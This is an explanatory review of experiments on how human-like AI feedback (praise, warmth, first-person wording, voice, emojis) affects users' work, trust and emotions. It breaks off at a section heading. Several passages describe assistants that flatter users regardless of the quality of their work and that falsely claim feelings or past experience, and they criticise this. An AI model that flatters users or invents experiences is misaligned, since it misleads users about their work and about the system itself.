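# Human-like verbal feedback from AI assistants: effects on task performance and emotion

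## Human-like feedback and why people respond to it

AI assistants comment on people's work, for example by flagging a bug in a programmer's code or telling a pupil that an essay lacks evidence. This feedback is human-like when it is worded or voiced as a person would give it, with praise, empathy, humour or first-person speech. Since the 1990s, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether human-like features in machines change how people work and how they feel while working.

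If a user's spreadsheet total misses the last row of figures, a plain correction would read, "The total in B14 leaves out row 13. Change the range to B2:B13." A friendly colleague might say, "Nice work so far! I think one row got away from us, though. The total in B14 leaves out row 13, which catches me out all the time. Change the range to B2:B13 and you're done."

Both versions name the same error and give the same remedy, but the friendly one is 23 words longer, nearly three times the length. It adds praise, uses "I" to share the blame, and claims past experience that no software has. Its "I think" also makes a definite error sound merely possible, so the change in tone alters the content. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks tested how a similar contrast affects readers. University students read a feedback dialogue, and the researchers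 varied the politeness of the wording and whether the stated author was a chatbot or a human teacher.

### Features, perceptions and results

"Nice work so far!" is emotional feedback, the part of a message that praises, encourages or consoles and carries no information about the task. The sentence about row 13 is informative feedback, which explains what is right or wrong, why, and what to do next. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one caused an effect. A message also gives an impression of the assistant's warmth, meaning the friendliness and good intent its wording expresses, and of its competence, meaning the capability and coherence it shows. The friendly correction is meant to sound warm, but its "I think" may make the assistant seem less competent.

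Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish human-likeness from anthropomorphism in robots, and the distinction also applies to text. Human-likeness is the extent to which a machine's design includes elements meant to mimic people. Anthropomorphism occurs when a user attributes human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The two often occur together, and sometimes neither is present, but either can occur without the other. A designer may add jokes and a first name while users still see a form-filling program, or a bare error message may strike a tired user as spiteful. Researchers therefore need to ask users directly how human-like an assistant seems, and those ratings are its perceived human-likeness.

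Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, tested how three features of a chatbot affect how human-like people rate it. Their 244 participants labelled images with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then talked with it about its mistakes. The chatbot was either "Jamie", with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", and it either used emojis or didn't. Its apologies and excuses were either full of sadness and self-blame or purely factual. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far it had qualities such as intentions, consciousness and emotions. The human identity raised the average rating from 3.21 to 3.64, and emojis raised it from 3.20 to 3.65. Emotional wording raised it from 2.70 to 4.14, more than three times as much as either, but still only to about the middle of the scale.

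These ratings are self-reports, and so is most of what people say about whether feedback helped them. Researchers can measure performance more directly by counting errors, timing the work, or having the finished piece judged by someone who does not know which feedback the user had. Where the aim is learning, they usually measure retention (remembering what was taught) and transfer (applying it to new problems). The spreadsheet user shows retention by including the last row next month, and transfer by noticing that a chart leaves out its last data point. Li and colleagues used both observed behaviour and self-reports. They coded 976 messages for how much comfort people gave the chatbot, but measured practical help only by asking whether people would be willing to give it. They did not test whether anyone labelled images better.

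### How to read an effect size

An effect size describes how large a difference is, regardless of how many people were in the study. The usual one for comparing two groups, d, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At a d of 0.5, the average person in the higher group outscores roughly 69% of the lower group. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, emotional wording raised perceived human-likeness by 1.44 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.27, so d was about 1.1. The same wording raised willingness to help from 3.76 to 4.11 on a five-point scale, a d of about 0.3.

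The p value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the wording made no difference. Researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p value depends heavily on sample size. A d of 0.2 gives a p of about 0.5 with 20 people in each group and far below 0.001 with 1,000 in each. A significant effect may therefore be too small to matter, and a small study may miss a useful one.

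### Why wording might matter

The oldest of the main accounts is the thesis that "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", as Nass and Moon write in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation. They argue that because anything that acted socially was a person for nearly all of human history, people respond to social cues immediately and correct this response only with effort. Their main example is politeness. People rated a computer's performance more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

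Reeves and Nass insisted that treating computers socially is not anthropomorphism, which they defined as a sincere but mistaken belief that the machine is human. Their participants knew they were using a computer and did not think they were treating it socially. If the thesis is right, praise from an assistant should please people much as a colleague's praise does, and curtness should hurt, even in plain text. (The section on praise discusses a 1997 experiment in which computers flattered their users.) It also follows that asking users whether a friendly tone affected them is a poor test, because they would be unlikely to notice the effect.

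In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose a three-factor theory of when people see human qualities in things. The factors are knowledge about humans that comes easily to mind and seems to fit the case, the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do, and the wish for company. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* illustrates the wish to predict with drivers who don't think about their car when it starts, but attribute a mind to it and get angry with it when it won't. The same article reports an experiment in which people anthropomorphised products more readily when the products behaved unpredictably.

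For feedback, this suggests that users will apply what they know about people to an assistant that has a name and says "I", and that inconsistent marking will make them look for a motive. Lonely users should respond more to warmth than users with plenty of company. The same friendly sentence would then affect some users much more than others, and an average across all users would not show this difference.

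The two accounts disagree about how human-like design affects people's responses. If social responses are mindless, friendly wording could change someone's work without changing how human the assistant seems to them. Phillips and de Visser think it more likely that the design works at least partly by leading people to see the assistant as human-like. The results of Li and colleagues are mostly consistent with this view, since empathy for the chatbot accounted for part of the extra help and comfort that a human identity and emotional wording prompted people to give. Emojis fit it less well, because they raised the comfort people gave without a clear rise in empathy.

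Social presence, the feeling of being with another social being during an interaction, is a third way to describe why people respond to human-like feedback. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) gathered 233 findings from 152 studies on what produces this feeling, focusing mainly on virtual reality. Text can produce it too. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that a conversational, human-sounding style still raises social presence in chatbot users, although the effects were generally smaller than in the original. If social presence is what matters, praise should feel warmer and criticism more embarrassing when someone seems to be there.

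All of these accounts also give reasons to expect harm, mainly through distraction. Users who feel they are in company attend to the assistant, perhaps wondering how to reply or whether it is disappointed. Users who look for intentions behind a comment have to think about them. Both probably take attention away from the task. Feedback intervention theory (see the section on wording) similarly predicts distraction from comments that draw people's attention to themselves. The most obvious harm is lost time. *Keep it short* (2022), which compares three reply styles for a voice assistant on eight typical requests, argues that the trend towards humanised assistants has clearly made them less efficient. Listeners can't skip 23 friendly words as readers can, and they have to hear them again at every correction.

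If people trust a warm assistant as they would a warm colleague, they will probably be more prone to over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. Designers who reward an assistant for pleasing its users also risk sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or good advice.

### The 1997 reciprocity experiment

Early studies of computers as social actors mostly recorded attitudes. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether a computer could change people's behaviour. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups and gave everyone two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the person needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, participants could help a computer by comparing colours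 on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception. They chose how many comparisons to make. Half worked on the computer that had run their search, and half on another, identical computer.

Both groups had received equally good help, and only one switched computers, so the help alone cannot explain a difference between them. Those who stayed with the helpful computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who switched. They also worked longer (104.4 seconds against 60.3), got more comparisons right (4.47 against 3.19), and reported feeling happier.

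After mediocre help, the pattern reversed. People who stayed with the unhelpful computer made more mistakes and felt worse than those who switched to another. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation, and they report it for the quality of people's work and their mood, but not for the amount of work they did.

Both groups that got good help worked at about the same pace, roughly ten seconds a comparison, so the extra work came mostly from staying longer. The number of correct answers rose by less than the number of comparisons, and the paper does not explain what total the correct answers are out of, so "higher quality" is its weakest claim. The printed test statistics look too large for the significance levels beside them, so an effect size calculated from them would not be safe to repeat, though the averages are.

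The experiment predates language models by more than twenty years. Fogg and Nass varied how useful the computer was but not how it spoke, and users were working to help the computer rather than doing their own jobs. The experiment is early evidence that a computer's conduct can raise or lower effort and mood together. The retaliation finding may be more useful to people designing feedback. Corrections that waste users' time could lead them to work carelessly in return, and the experiment gives no reason to think that kind words would prevent this.

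Later attempts to repeat these findings have had little success. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) had students rank desert survival items with advice from a computer. The helpful version gave relevant facts and a final score of 47 out of 50, and the unhelpful one gave irrelevant facts and a score of 13. Among the 54 students analysed, helpfulness made no significant difference to the number of colour rankings they then did as a favour. This is weak evidence, because that number varied enormously between students, and with groups of 24 and 30 the study could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

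*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the politeness study using the original scripts, and its result is harder to dismiss. In the original, with ten people in each condition, participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.6 when they answered questions about it on that same computer and 4.5 when they answered on another. In the replication, with 132 people, both averages were 5.7 (d = −0.03). Heyselaar had planned for a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5, so the study would very likely have detected an effect as large as the original. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar, but concedes that participants may have been polite to both computers because they now assume all computers share their data.

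That result refutes the claim that everyone always responds, whatever the machine. It is less relevant to the friendly spreadsheet correction, because the replication, like the original, avoided the word "I" and any hint of emotion. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the thesis will hold for language models, since they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. Even so, people seem unlikely to treat them the same as humans. In *One size fits all?* (2026), people did not show robots the consideration they show other people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 2,658 people judged what is socially appropriate in two economic games and applied different norms to a language model acting for someone than to a human. For instance, they found it more acceptable to reject a generous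 offer when it came from a model.

Some social responses persist in newer settings. In Schneider (2020), *How Users Reciprocate to Alexa*, 120 people played a game with an Amazon Echo speaker. Those who were told that they and the assistant would later get a joint score suggested more cities for the game, the study's measure of help, than those who expected an individual score. The experimenters produced this effect with one remark about being on the same side, without changing the assistant's personality.

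## Choosing the human-like features of a message

Designers can separately adjust at least eight features that make an assistant sound more human. The assistant can use the first person, claim feelings or past experience, talk about its relationship with the user, go by a name, express emotion, make jokes, add emojis, or speak aloud. These features differ in how human they make the assistant seem, and some involve untrue claims.

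### Five kinds of human-like behaviour

Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like things that ChatGPT writes. They took 2,000 replies from a public collection of conversations, half at random and half because the replies contained words such as "I", "you" and "we". They also wrote 100 prompts meant to draw out human-like answers and put them to four older OpenAI models. Two coders found 17 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into five dimensions:

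- **Simulating inner experience:** wording that suggests thought, a body or a conscience, such as "I think" or even "I see".
- **Social relational framing:** building rapport, steering the conversation and showing manners, as in "I apologize for the confusion".
- **Autonomy and agency:** choices, motives and refusals, as in "I made several changes".
- **Identity:** a style, a role or a reference to itself, as in "As an AI language model, I can understand that".
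- **Emotion and affect:** enthusiasm, sympathy and emotional tone, as in "Glad you enjoyed it!"

The coders interpreted human-likeness broadly. They counted a disclaimer that opens "As an AI language model, I cannot" as human-like, even though its purpose is to remind people that they are using software. They also counted ordinary reasoning, so a correction that includes an explanation can't score zero, and a designer has no reason to aim for zero. The list is more useful for checking which behaviours an assistant shows and whether anyone chose them. It has no separate entry for humour, emojis or voice, and Karami and colleagues did not measure how users react to any of the behaviours.

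Researchers found that the way a user writes changes how the assistant replies. Technical questions mostly drew statements about the assistant's limits, emotional messages drew sympathy, and role-play drew the most human-like replies. If a designer sets no rule for how the assistant should reply, a user who types "this stupid sheet is wrong again" may well get a different personality from one who types "check B14".

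### One correction, rewritten feature by feature

The plain spreadsheet correction was "The total in B14 leaves out row 13. Change the range to B2:B13." The examples below show what each feature would add.

| Feature | Words added | What a reader may infer | Is it true of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person speech | "I checked the total in B14" | Someone examined the formula and stands behind the finding | The checking is true if the software really read the formula |
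| Name and identity | "Sam here." | A particular individual is writing, perhaps a person | True as a product name, false if Sam passes for a colleague |
| Expressed emotion | "Oh no, so close!" | The assistant cares how the sheet turns out | It states no fact, but no designer can vouch for the caring |
| Claim of feeling or experience | "I used to make this mistake too, and I hated it." | The assistant has a past and feelings about it | The past is false, and no designer can vouch for the feeling |
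| Humour | "Thirteen, unlucky for some." | The error is minor and both parties can laugh at it | It states no fact, but the error may not be minor |
| Emoji | 🙂 | Someone is smiling | Nobody is |
| Talk of a relationship | "We make a great team!" | The two have a partnership that will last | Barely, and any memory of the user depends on the product |
| Voice | The same words, read aloud | A speaker with a sex, an age and an accent | The sound is real, the speaker is not |

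Put together, the written version runs: "Sam here. I checked the total in B14, and it leaves out row 13. Oh no, so close! I used to make this mistake too, and I hated it. Thirteen, unlucky for some 🙂 Change the range to B2:B13. We make a great team!" That is 43 words instead of 13, and the remedy starts at the 34th word instead of the ninth. (The section on testing explains how to compare styles at matched lengths.)

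First-person speech matters less than its prominence suggests. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults put 20 preset questions to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, but half the participants saw them introduced with "Here's what I found" and half with "Here's what the system found". The pronoun made no difference to how human-like people rated the system or to how trustworthy they found it overall. On individual topics, "I" led people to rate information about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but information about careers as less accurate and riskier. This was only a small change to the introduction, though, and an assistant that says "I" in every sentence might have a larger effect.

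Designers who want to avoid "I" can leave out the speaker instead of writing "the system". In The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, ChatGPT defends the pronoun by offering stilted alternatives such as "The system suggests trying another approach". The essayist asks why it couldn't just write "Try another approach". The plain spreadsheet correction is written this way. "I" is still useful where it tells the user what the software did, as in "I checked B14 but not the other sheets".

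Emotional wording has a much larger effect, as the image-labelling experiment showed. It is also the feature most likely to lead a designer to make a false statement while trying to sound friendly. According to *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, users' beliefs that large language models have emotions or consciousness often diverge from expert opinion and are distinct from beliefs about the models' intelligence. An assistant that says it hated a mistake encourages users to believe it has emotions, but gives them no reason to think it knows about spreadsheets.

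Talk of a relationship may encourage such beliefs as well. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) tested this by asking people to rate how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, after watching one of three short videos or none. The videos explained how the models generate text, presented them as tools, or presented them as social partners capable of real connection. People who saw the social-partner video rated the models as having more mental capacity. The experiment shows that people's beliefs are easy to change, but it didn't test whether an assistant's own messages, such as "We make a great team!", would change them.

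Most of the kindness in the long version doesn't depend on the made-up experience. An assistant could say "I used to make this mistake too" to reassure the user that the error is nothing to be ashamed of. "Totals often miss a row that someone adds later" is just as reassuring, and it is also true and helps the user know what to watch for next time.

### How much warmth, and how much competence

Designers who know that warm wording has an effect still need to know how much of it to use. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of warm wording. The 115 participants, who were 21 on average, each discussed one topic (biology, nineteenth-century US history, healthy living or relationships) with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. They all knew that the chatbot was an AI.

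For 58 of the participants, the researchers prompted the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and, independently, of competence. For each of the nine combinations, participants had two exchanges with the chatbot and then rated it from 1 to 7. The other 57 participants followed the same procedure with cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings).

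The table gives the change in average rating, in points, as warmth or competence rose from its lowest level.

| Rating | Warmth: to middle | Warmth: to highest | Competence: to middle | Competence: to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.0 | +1.3 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Trust | +0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Usefulness | +0.7 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| Frustration | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.0 | −2.2 |
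| Closeness to the AI | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Competence improved ratings of trust, usefulness and frustration, the ratings that matter most for a correction, three to six times as much as warmth did. Warmth did more to raise ratings of human-likeness and closeness. An organisation that wants people to trust its assistant and be less frustrated with it should therefore improve the assistant's answers first.

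Most of the gain from warmth came by the middle level. People rated the warmest version 1.1 points warmer than the middle one, but not significantly more human-like or trustworthy. The levelling-off for competence is harder to interpret. People rated the highest level only half a point more competent than the middle one, so the prompts may not have made the model much better, and trust still rose by a third of a point.

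Competence also made the chatbot seem warmer. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased warmth ratings by 1.1 points, while raising warmth by the same step increased competence ratings by only 0.4. Users who complain that an assistant is cold may be reacting partly to how competent its answers are.

The empathy results follow a similar pattern. At its highest level, affective empathy ("That must be so frustrating," in the spreadsheet case) raised human-likeness by half a point but had no detectable effect on trust or usefulness. Cognitive empathy ("You probably added row 13 after writing the formula") raised trust by half a point and usefulness by 0.9. But the prompts for cognitive empathy raised ratings of competence by 0.8 and ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.3. People may simply have been getting better answers, so this finding, too, may mostly reflect competence.

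Kadambi and colleagues' analysis gives little support to their suggestion that a very friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human than a balanced one. The effect of warmth on human-likeness did not depend significantly on the level of competence (p = 0.154). Their d values, such as 0.72 for the full effect of competence on trust, are not comparable with the d defined earlier, because they match the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. The differences in points are therefore safer to use.

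The gaps would probably be smaller in a real product, for several reasons. Each participant saw every level in one sitting, so a cold reply could have seemed colder next to a gushing one. The general instruction to the model defined warmth as including trustworthiness, so the instruction itself may have produced some of the effect on trust. The lowest levels were probably worse than anything a company would release. An assistant with ordinary good manners may already be at the middle level of warmth and have little to gain from more. The paper does not print the wording for the three levels, so designers cannot copy the "medium" wording from it.

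Older users, however, might respond to warmth more strongly than the young adults who talked to Gemini. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 Americans from four generations on the pronoun and voice features and found consistently lower anthropomorphism among those aged 18 to 26.

People also rated the chatbot about 0.7 to 0.8 points more human-like when they talked about relationships or healthy living than when they talked about history or biology, but their trust in it did not differ significantly. Feedback on a spreadsheet is closer to the factual topics, so the same friendly sentence will probably seem less human-like there than in advice about a breakup.

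All of these results are ratings. Participants didn't do a task that the researchers could score, so the experiment can't show whether they learned more biology from the competent version, let alone whether they would have corrected a formula faster. A sensible approach for designers is to make the correction accurate and specific and add only a little warmth. An assistant might write, "Nearly there. The total in B14 leaves out row 13, perhaps because you added it later. Change the range to B2:B13."

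### Words compared with pictures

Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence*, compared a chatbot's face with its wording. They showed 103 users of online medical services in China six videos, each about a minute long, in which a chatbot asked a patient about mild symptoms and referred them to a doctor. The chatbot had an animated cartoon face, a still portrait or no picture, and its wording was either human-like or machine-like. In the human-like wording, it was called Xiaoling, introduced itself, and used phrases such as "Nice to meet you" and "Have a nice day". In the machine-like wording, it was called "service assistant" and used commands such as "start" and "quit".

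Human-like wording raised perceived human-likeness from 3.76 to 4.83 on a seven-point scale. An animated face, compared with no picture, raised it from 4.04 to 4.57, about half as much. The wording also raised social presence by 1.0 point, and the face raised it by about 0.5.

The researchers also asked how likable, sociable and friendly the chatbot seemed. With machine-like wording, adding a still portrait raised the rating from 4.20 to 4.52. With human-like wording, the portrait made almost no difference (5.50 without it and 5.49 with it). Human-like wording with no picture also scored higher than machine-like wording with an animated face (4.98). A team that has already written human-like greetings can probably skip the portrait.

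The experiment can't show which words caused the effect, because the name, greetings, thanks and goodbyes all changed together. The machine-like version was also unusually bare. For most products, a chatbot that writes clear sentences without pleasantries would have been a fairer comparison.

In Li, Luximon and Zhang's statistical model of how the ratings moved together, people who found the chatbot likable and friendly also tended to trust it. Finding it lifelike or conscious had no significant direct link with trust. If these results hold up, an assistant could gain the trust that comes with friendliness without pretending to be a person. But the researchers did not report whether people trusted one version of the chatbot more than another. People who like a chatbot may also just give it high marks on every question, and the participants were watching someone else's consultation, with no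 symptoms of their own at stake.

### Voice, and what happens when the advice is wrong

Adding speech has a larger effect than changing a pronoun. In the experiment by Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, half the participants also heard the answers in a synthetic voice. They rated the system as more human-like, though by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. They also rated the information as more accurate, although the answers were identical. Spoken feedback therefore calls for caution, since it could lead to over-reliance, which the section on reliability discusses.

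Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023), in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, tested what happens when people can find out whether the advice is good. They put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four, and each team had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a hard puzzle. An audio-only assistant called the Puzzle Master gave six clues at fixed times. The clues were true for half the teams and false for the other half. Within each half, some teams heard a recorded actor and the others heard an obviously robotic voice.

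The human voice raised the assistant's perceived human-likeness by about 2.5 points when the clues were false and lowered it by about 2.4 points when they were true, on a scale built from five five-point questions. This reversal was statistically significant, though voice and clue quality together explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding teammate to struggle with the puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know things they didn't, but this is a guess made after the fact. The reversal means that a designer can't predict how human an assistant will seem from its list of features alone.

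Teams with true clues trusted the assistant far more than teams with false ones. This is expected, because the trust questionnaire partly measured whether teams found the clues helpful. Voice had no significant effect on trust or perceived intelligence. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had solved 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven steps than teams with false clues. By the end, the gap was 1.2 steps and no longer significant, as several of the misled teams stopped listening to the assistant and caught up quickly.

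Voice also made no significant difference to the number of steps solved, but there were only five teams for each combination of voice and clues, and Westby and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect. Their conclusion that "function matters more than form" is well supported as far as function goes, but the experiment doesn't settle whether the voice helps or hurts people's work.

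One voice experiment found that speech made information seem more accurate, while the other found that a human voice had no effect on trust. These results seem to conflict, but the first experiment compared speech with silence and the second compared an actor's voice with a robot's. It probably also matters that people asking preset questions could not check the answers, whereas the puzzle teams could try a clue and see it fail. A pleasant voice may therefore matter most when users can't yet tell good feedback from bad, as is usual for beginners. The reversal in the puzzle experiment also implies that developers who test a new voice only on flawless scripted answers will learn little about how it comes across when the assistant makes a mistake.

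## Using praise and reassurance to change how users feel

Designers who add praise or reassurance to a correction usually hope to change how the user feels about it. Someone who has just learned that a spreadsheet total is wrong may be annoyed or embarrassed, and a kind sentence is easy to generate. Experiments since 1997 have tested which feelings such sentences change and whether they give people a false idea of how well they are doing.

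### Praise that people know is empty

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a cooperative task with a computer that gave each person sincere praise, flattery or generic comments. People in the flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with their work, but they still reported a better mood than people who got generic comments. They also thought they had performed better, and they thought more highly of the computer and the interaction.

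That last result is awkward for anyone designing feedback on work. A user may know that an assistant puts "Nice work so far!" above every spreadsheet it checks and still think more highly of their own spreadsheet after reading it.

People who got sincere praise responded much as the flattered group did, but sincere praise may still have an advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 14 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. It did detect gains from flattery, so those gains were either very large or partly luck. Heyselaar failed to replicate the politeness study from the same line of research, which is a good reason to repeat this experiment with more people before relying on it.

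Users may enjoy flattery from a modern product and distrust it at the same time. In *When Flattery Backfires*, 167 people got product recommendations from a company's AI agent, which flattered them either a lot or a little. Those who got more flattery found the agent warmer but less authentic, and both impressions helped explain their opinion of the brand and whether they intended to buy. The pattern was the same for luxury and mass-market brands. Companies have an obvious motive to flatter customers through a sales agent, though, and people may be less suspicious of praise from software that checks their formulas.

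Praise that ignores the quality of the work is also a form of sycophancy. Cheng (2025) warns that people are drawn to AI that validates them, even when the validation may erode their judgement.

### What praise implies about ability

Praise from another person can be insulting when it implies low ability. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, describe research by Meyer and colleagues in which teachers read about two pupils who gave the same answer to an arithmetic problem. When both pupils solved an easy problem, and one was told "You have done very well; I'm pleased" while the other was told only that the answer was correct, the teachers judged the praised pupil to be less able. When both failed a hard problem and only one was scolded, the teachers judged the scolded pupil to be more able. They seem to have reasoned that people don't congratulate a capable person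 on something trivial, or get cross with someone who could not have done better.

When a person says "Great job!" after a simple sum, the praise can lower someone's opinion of their own ability because it suggests that the evaluator expects little of them. *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (Mishra, 2006) tested whether computer praise has the same effect by repeating an experiment of Meyer's with a computer as the evaluator. The computer praised or criticised participants for their results on easy and hard tasks. Participants responded to the comments but took them at "face value", without trying to work out what the computer must think of them. Mishra recalls in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024) that they preferred praise to criticism even when the praise was for something trivial.

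So in 2006, at least, a computer could praise easy work without giving offence. That is less certain now, because Mishra's participants saw very basic text on a screen, whereas a language model can refer to details of the user's own work. Such details give users more reason to believe that the software has formed an opinion of them, so praise for easy work could offend them. This is a guess, but a product team could easily test it by praising users for easy and hard tasks and asking how capable they feel.

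Bracken and colleagues expected insults from a computer to have a similar effect to insults from a person. Their 134 participants, all enrolled in a communication research course, read 30 trivia facts on a screen and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. In the praise version, the computer responded to right answers with comments such as "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" and to wrong answers with a request to try again. In the criticism version, it responded to right answers with just "OK" and to wrong answers with remarks such as "No, what is wrong with you". All participants read the comments, and half also heard them through headphones.

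According to the paper's abstract, people who got written criticism reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their ability, and remembered more. The detailed results give this little support. Overall, whether people were praised or criticized made no significant difference to any of these outcomes, or to how intelligent the computer seemed. Borderline evidence suggested that the effect of criticism on motivation depended on whether people heard it or only read it (p = 0.05), but there was no such evidence for ability or memory. The one clear difference was in how nice people found the computer, which averaged 2.99 on a nine-point scale for the version that praised them and 2.61 for the version that insulted them.

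The voice mattered more than the tone. People who only read the comments recalled an average of 10.8 facts later, compared with 8.0 for those who also heard them, and they rated their own ability slightly higher. Bracken and colleagues suggest that the voice, which came after a short delay, seemed stilted. They also ran only four sessions, apparently one for each version, so other differences between the sessions could have contributed.

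Nobody in that experiment got plain feedback, so it can't show whether praise is better than a bare "correct". Bracken and Lombard (2004), in *Social Presence and Children*, compared praise with neutral feedback in 42 children aged eight to ten. They conclude that children respond socially to computers and that these responses can improve recall and recognition. However, the sample is small, and children may welcome praise that adults would find silly.

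If users take praise at face value, it should be accurate. An assistant that writes "The formulas in column C are all correct" is praising the work and also telling the user which part of the sheet needs no further checking. If it writes "Great job!" at the top of a sheet with a wrong total, it encourages the user to believe the sheet is correct.

### Praise alongside corrections

The most realistic test of praise took place in a web design course at the University of Queensland. In *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the course's 425 students to one of two styles of AI feedback. For 10% of their grade, the students wrote study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, and reviewed each other's work. A language model commented on each draft question or review before the student submitted it. Both groups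 had the same prompt, but for one group the researchers also told the model to add praise, encouragement and emojis.

The friendly version opened with "Hey there!" and introduced itself as "your friendly AI helper". It told students "Awesome job!" and thanked them for their work at the end. It averaged 279 words, compared with 191 for the neutral version. The neutral version also included praise. Its section on strengths had comments such as "The question is clearly written", and one student in the neutral group wrote, "I feel a bit confident if it gives me a good comment". The experiment therefore compares feedback containing some praise with feedback containing much more.

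The researchers analysed data from the 381 students who took part in the tasks and consented. After the first four weeks, 103 students also answered a survey about eight emotions, and the researchers kept 101 of the replies. The table gives the median rating for each emotion.

| Emotion | Neutral feedback | With praise and emojis | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.31 | 3.12 | 0.984 |
| Hope | 3.38 | 3.29 | 0.773 |
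| Pride | 3.42 | 3.31 | 0.854 |
| Anger | 2.61 | 1.89 | 0.013 |
| Anxiety | 1.82 | 1.62 | 0.235 |
| Shame | 1.71 | 1.46 | 0.179 |
| Hopelessness | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.452 |
| Boredom | 2.81 | 2.47 | 0.212 |

Only anger differed significantly between students who received praise and those who did not, by the equivalent of roughly d = 0.5. Praise did not make students happier, more hopeful or prouder. Of the four survey questions about anger, the clearest gap was on whether students got annoyed about having to deal with the AI's suggestions (2.6 with praise, 3.2 without). That is plausible, because being told to redo something is irritating and a compliment beforehand could soften it.

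The anger result could be a fluke, however, because comparing eight emotions gives eight chances for one. If praise affected none of them and the eight were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.013 or lower. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.006 here. The anger result doesn't meet that threshold. But the correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as emotions are, so this doesn't prove that the result is a fluke.

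All eight medians were also lower in the praise group, including those for the pleasant emotions. Students in that group may have felt each emotion a little less strongly in response to the feedback, or tended to give lower ratings. Only about a quarter of the class answered the survey, and students who strongly disliked the emojis may have been among those who didn't. The journal version, *Emotionally enriched AI-generated feedback* (2025), has "Supporting student well-being" in its subtitle, but one emotion out of eight is weak evidence for that claim.

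Students who got the extra praise also rated the feedback as more useful. On a five-star scale, comments on their own questions averaged 4.57 with praise and 4.16 without, and comments on their reviews averaged 4.41 and 3.97. The first result is the safer one, because the average ranks printed for the reviews are impossibly high for the 194 ratings listed. Rating was voluntary, though, and the first result rests on only about 100 ratings, although students created 1,751 items during the course. Better ratings did not mean better work, since the quality of the finished items was the same in both groups. (The next section takes up effects on the work itself.)

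Students in the praise group spent slightly less time on the comments about their own questions, 71 seconds compared with 77, even though they had far more to read. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that praise may have left them satisfied with their drafts. They may also have learned to skip the pleasantries. Either would make corrections less annoying, but the first would be bad for a student whose draft needed work.

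Praise is probably not the best way to reduce anger. Kadambi and colleagues found that greater competence reduced frustration about three times as much as greater warmth did. In nearly a fifth of their comments, the Queensland students complained about quality or relevance, and one wrote, "The AI is asking me to do things I have already done". Another enjoyed the tasks less because of the wait for the feedback to appear. Removing repeated or mistaken suggestions would address these complaints directly and shorten the message.

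### A very large effect on happiness

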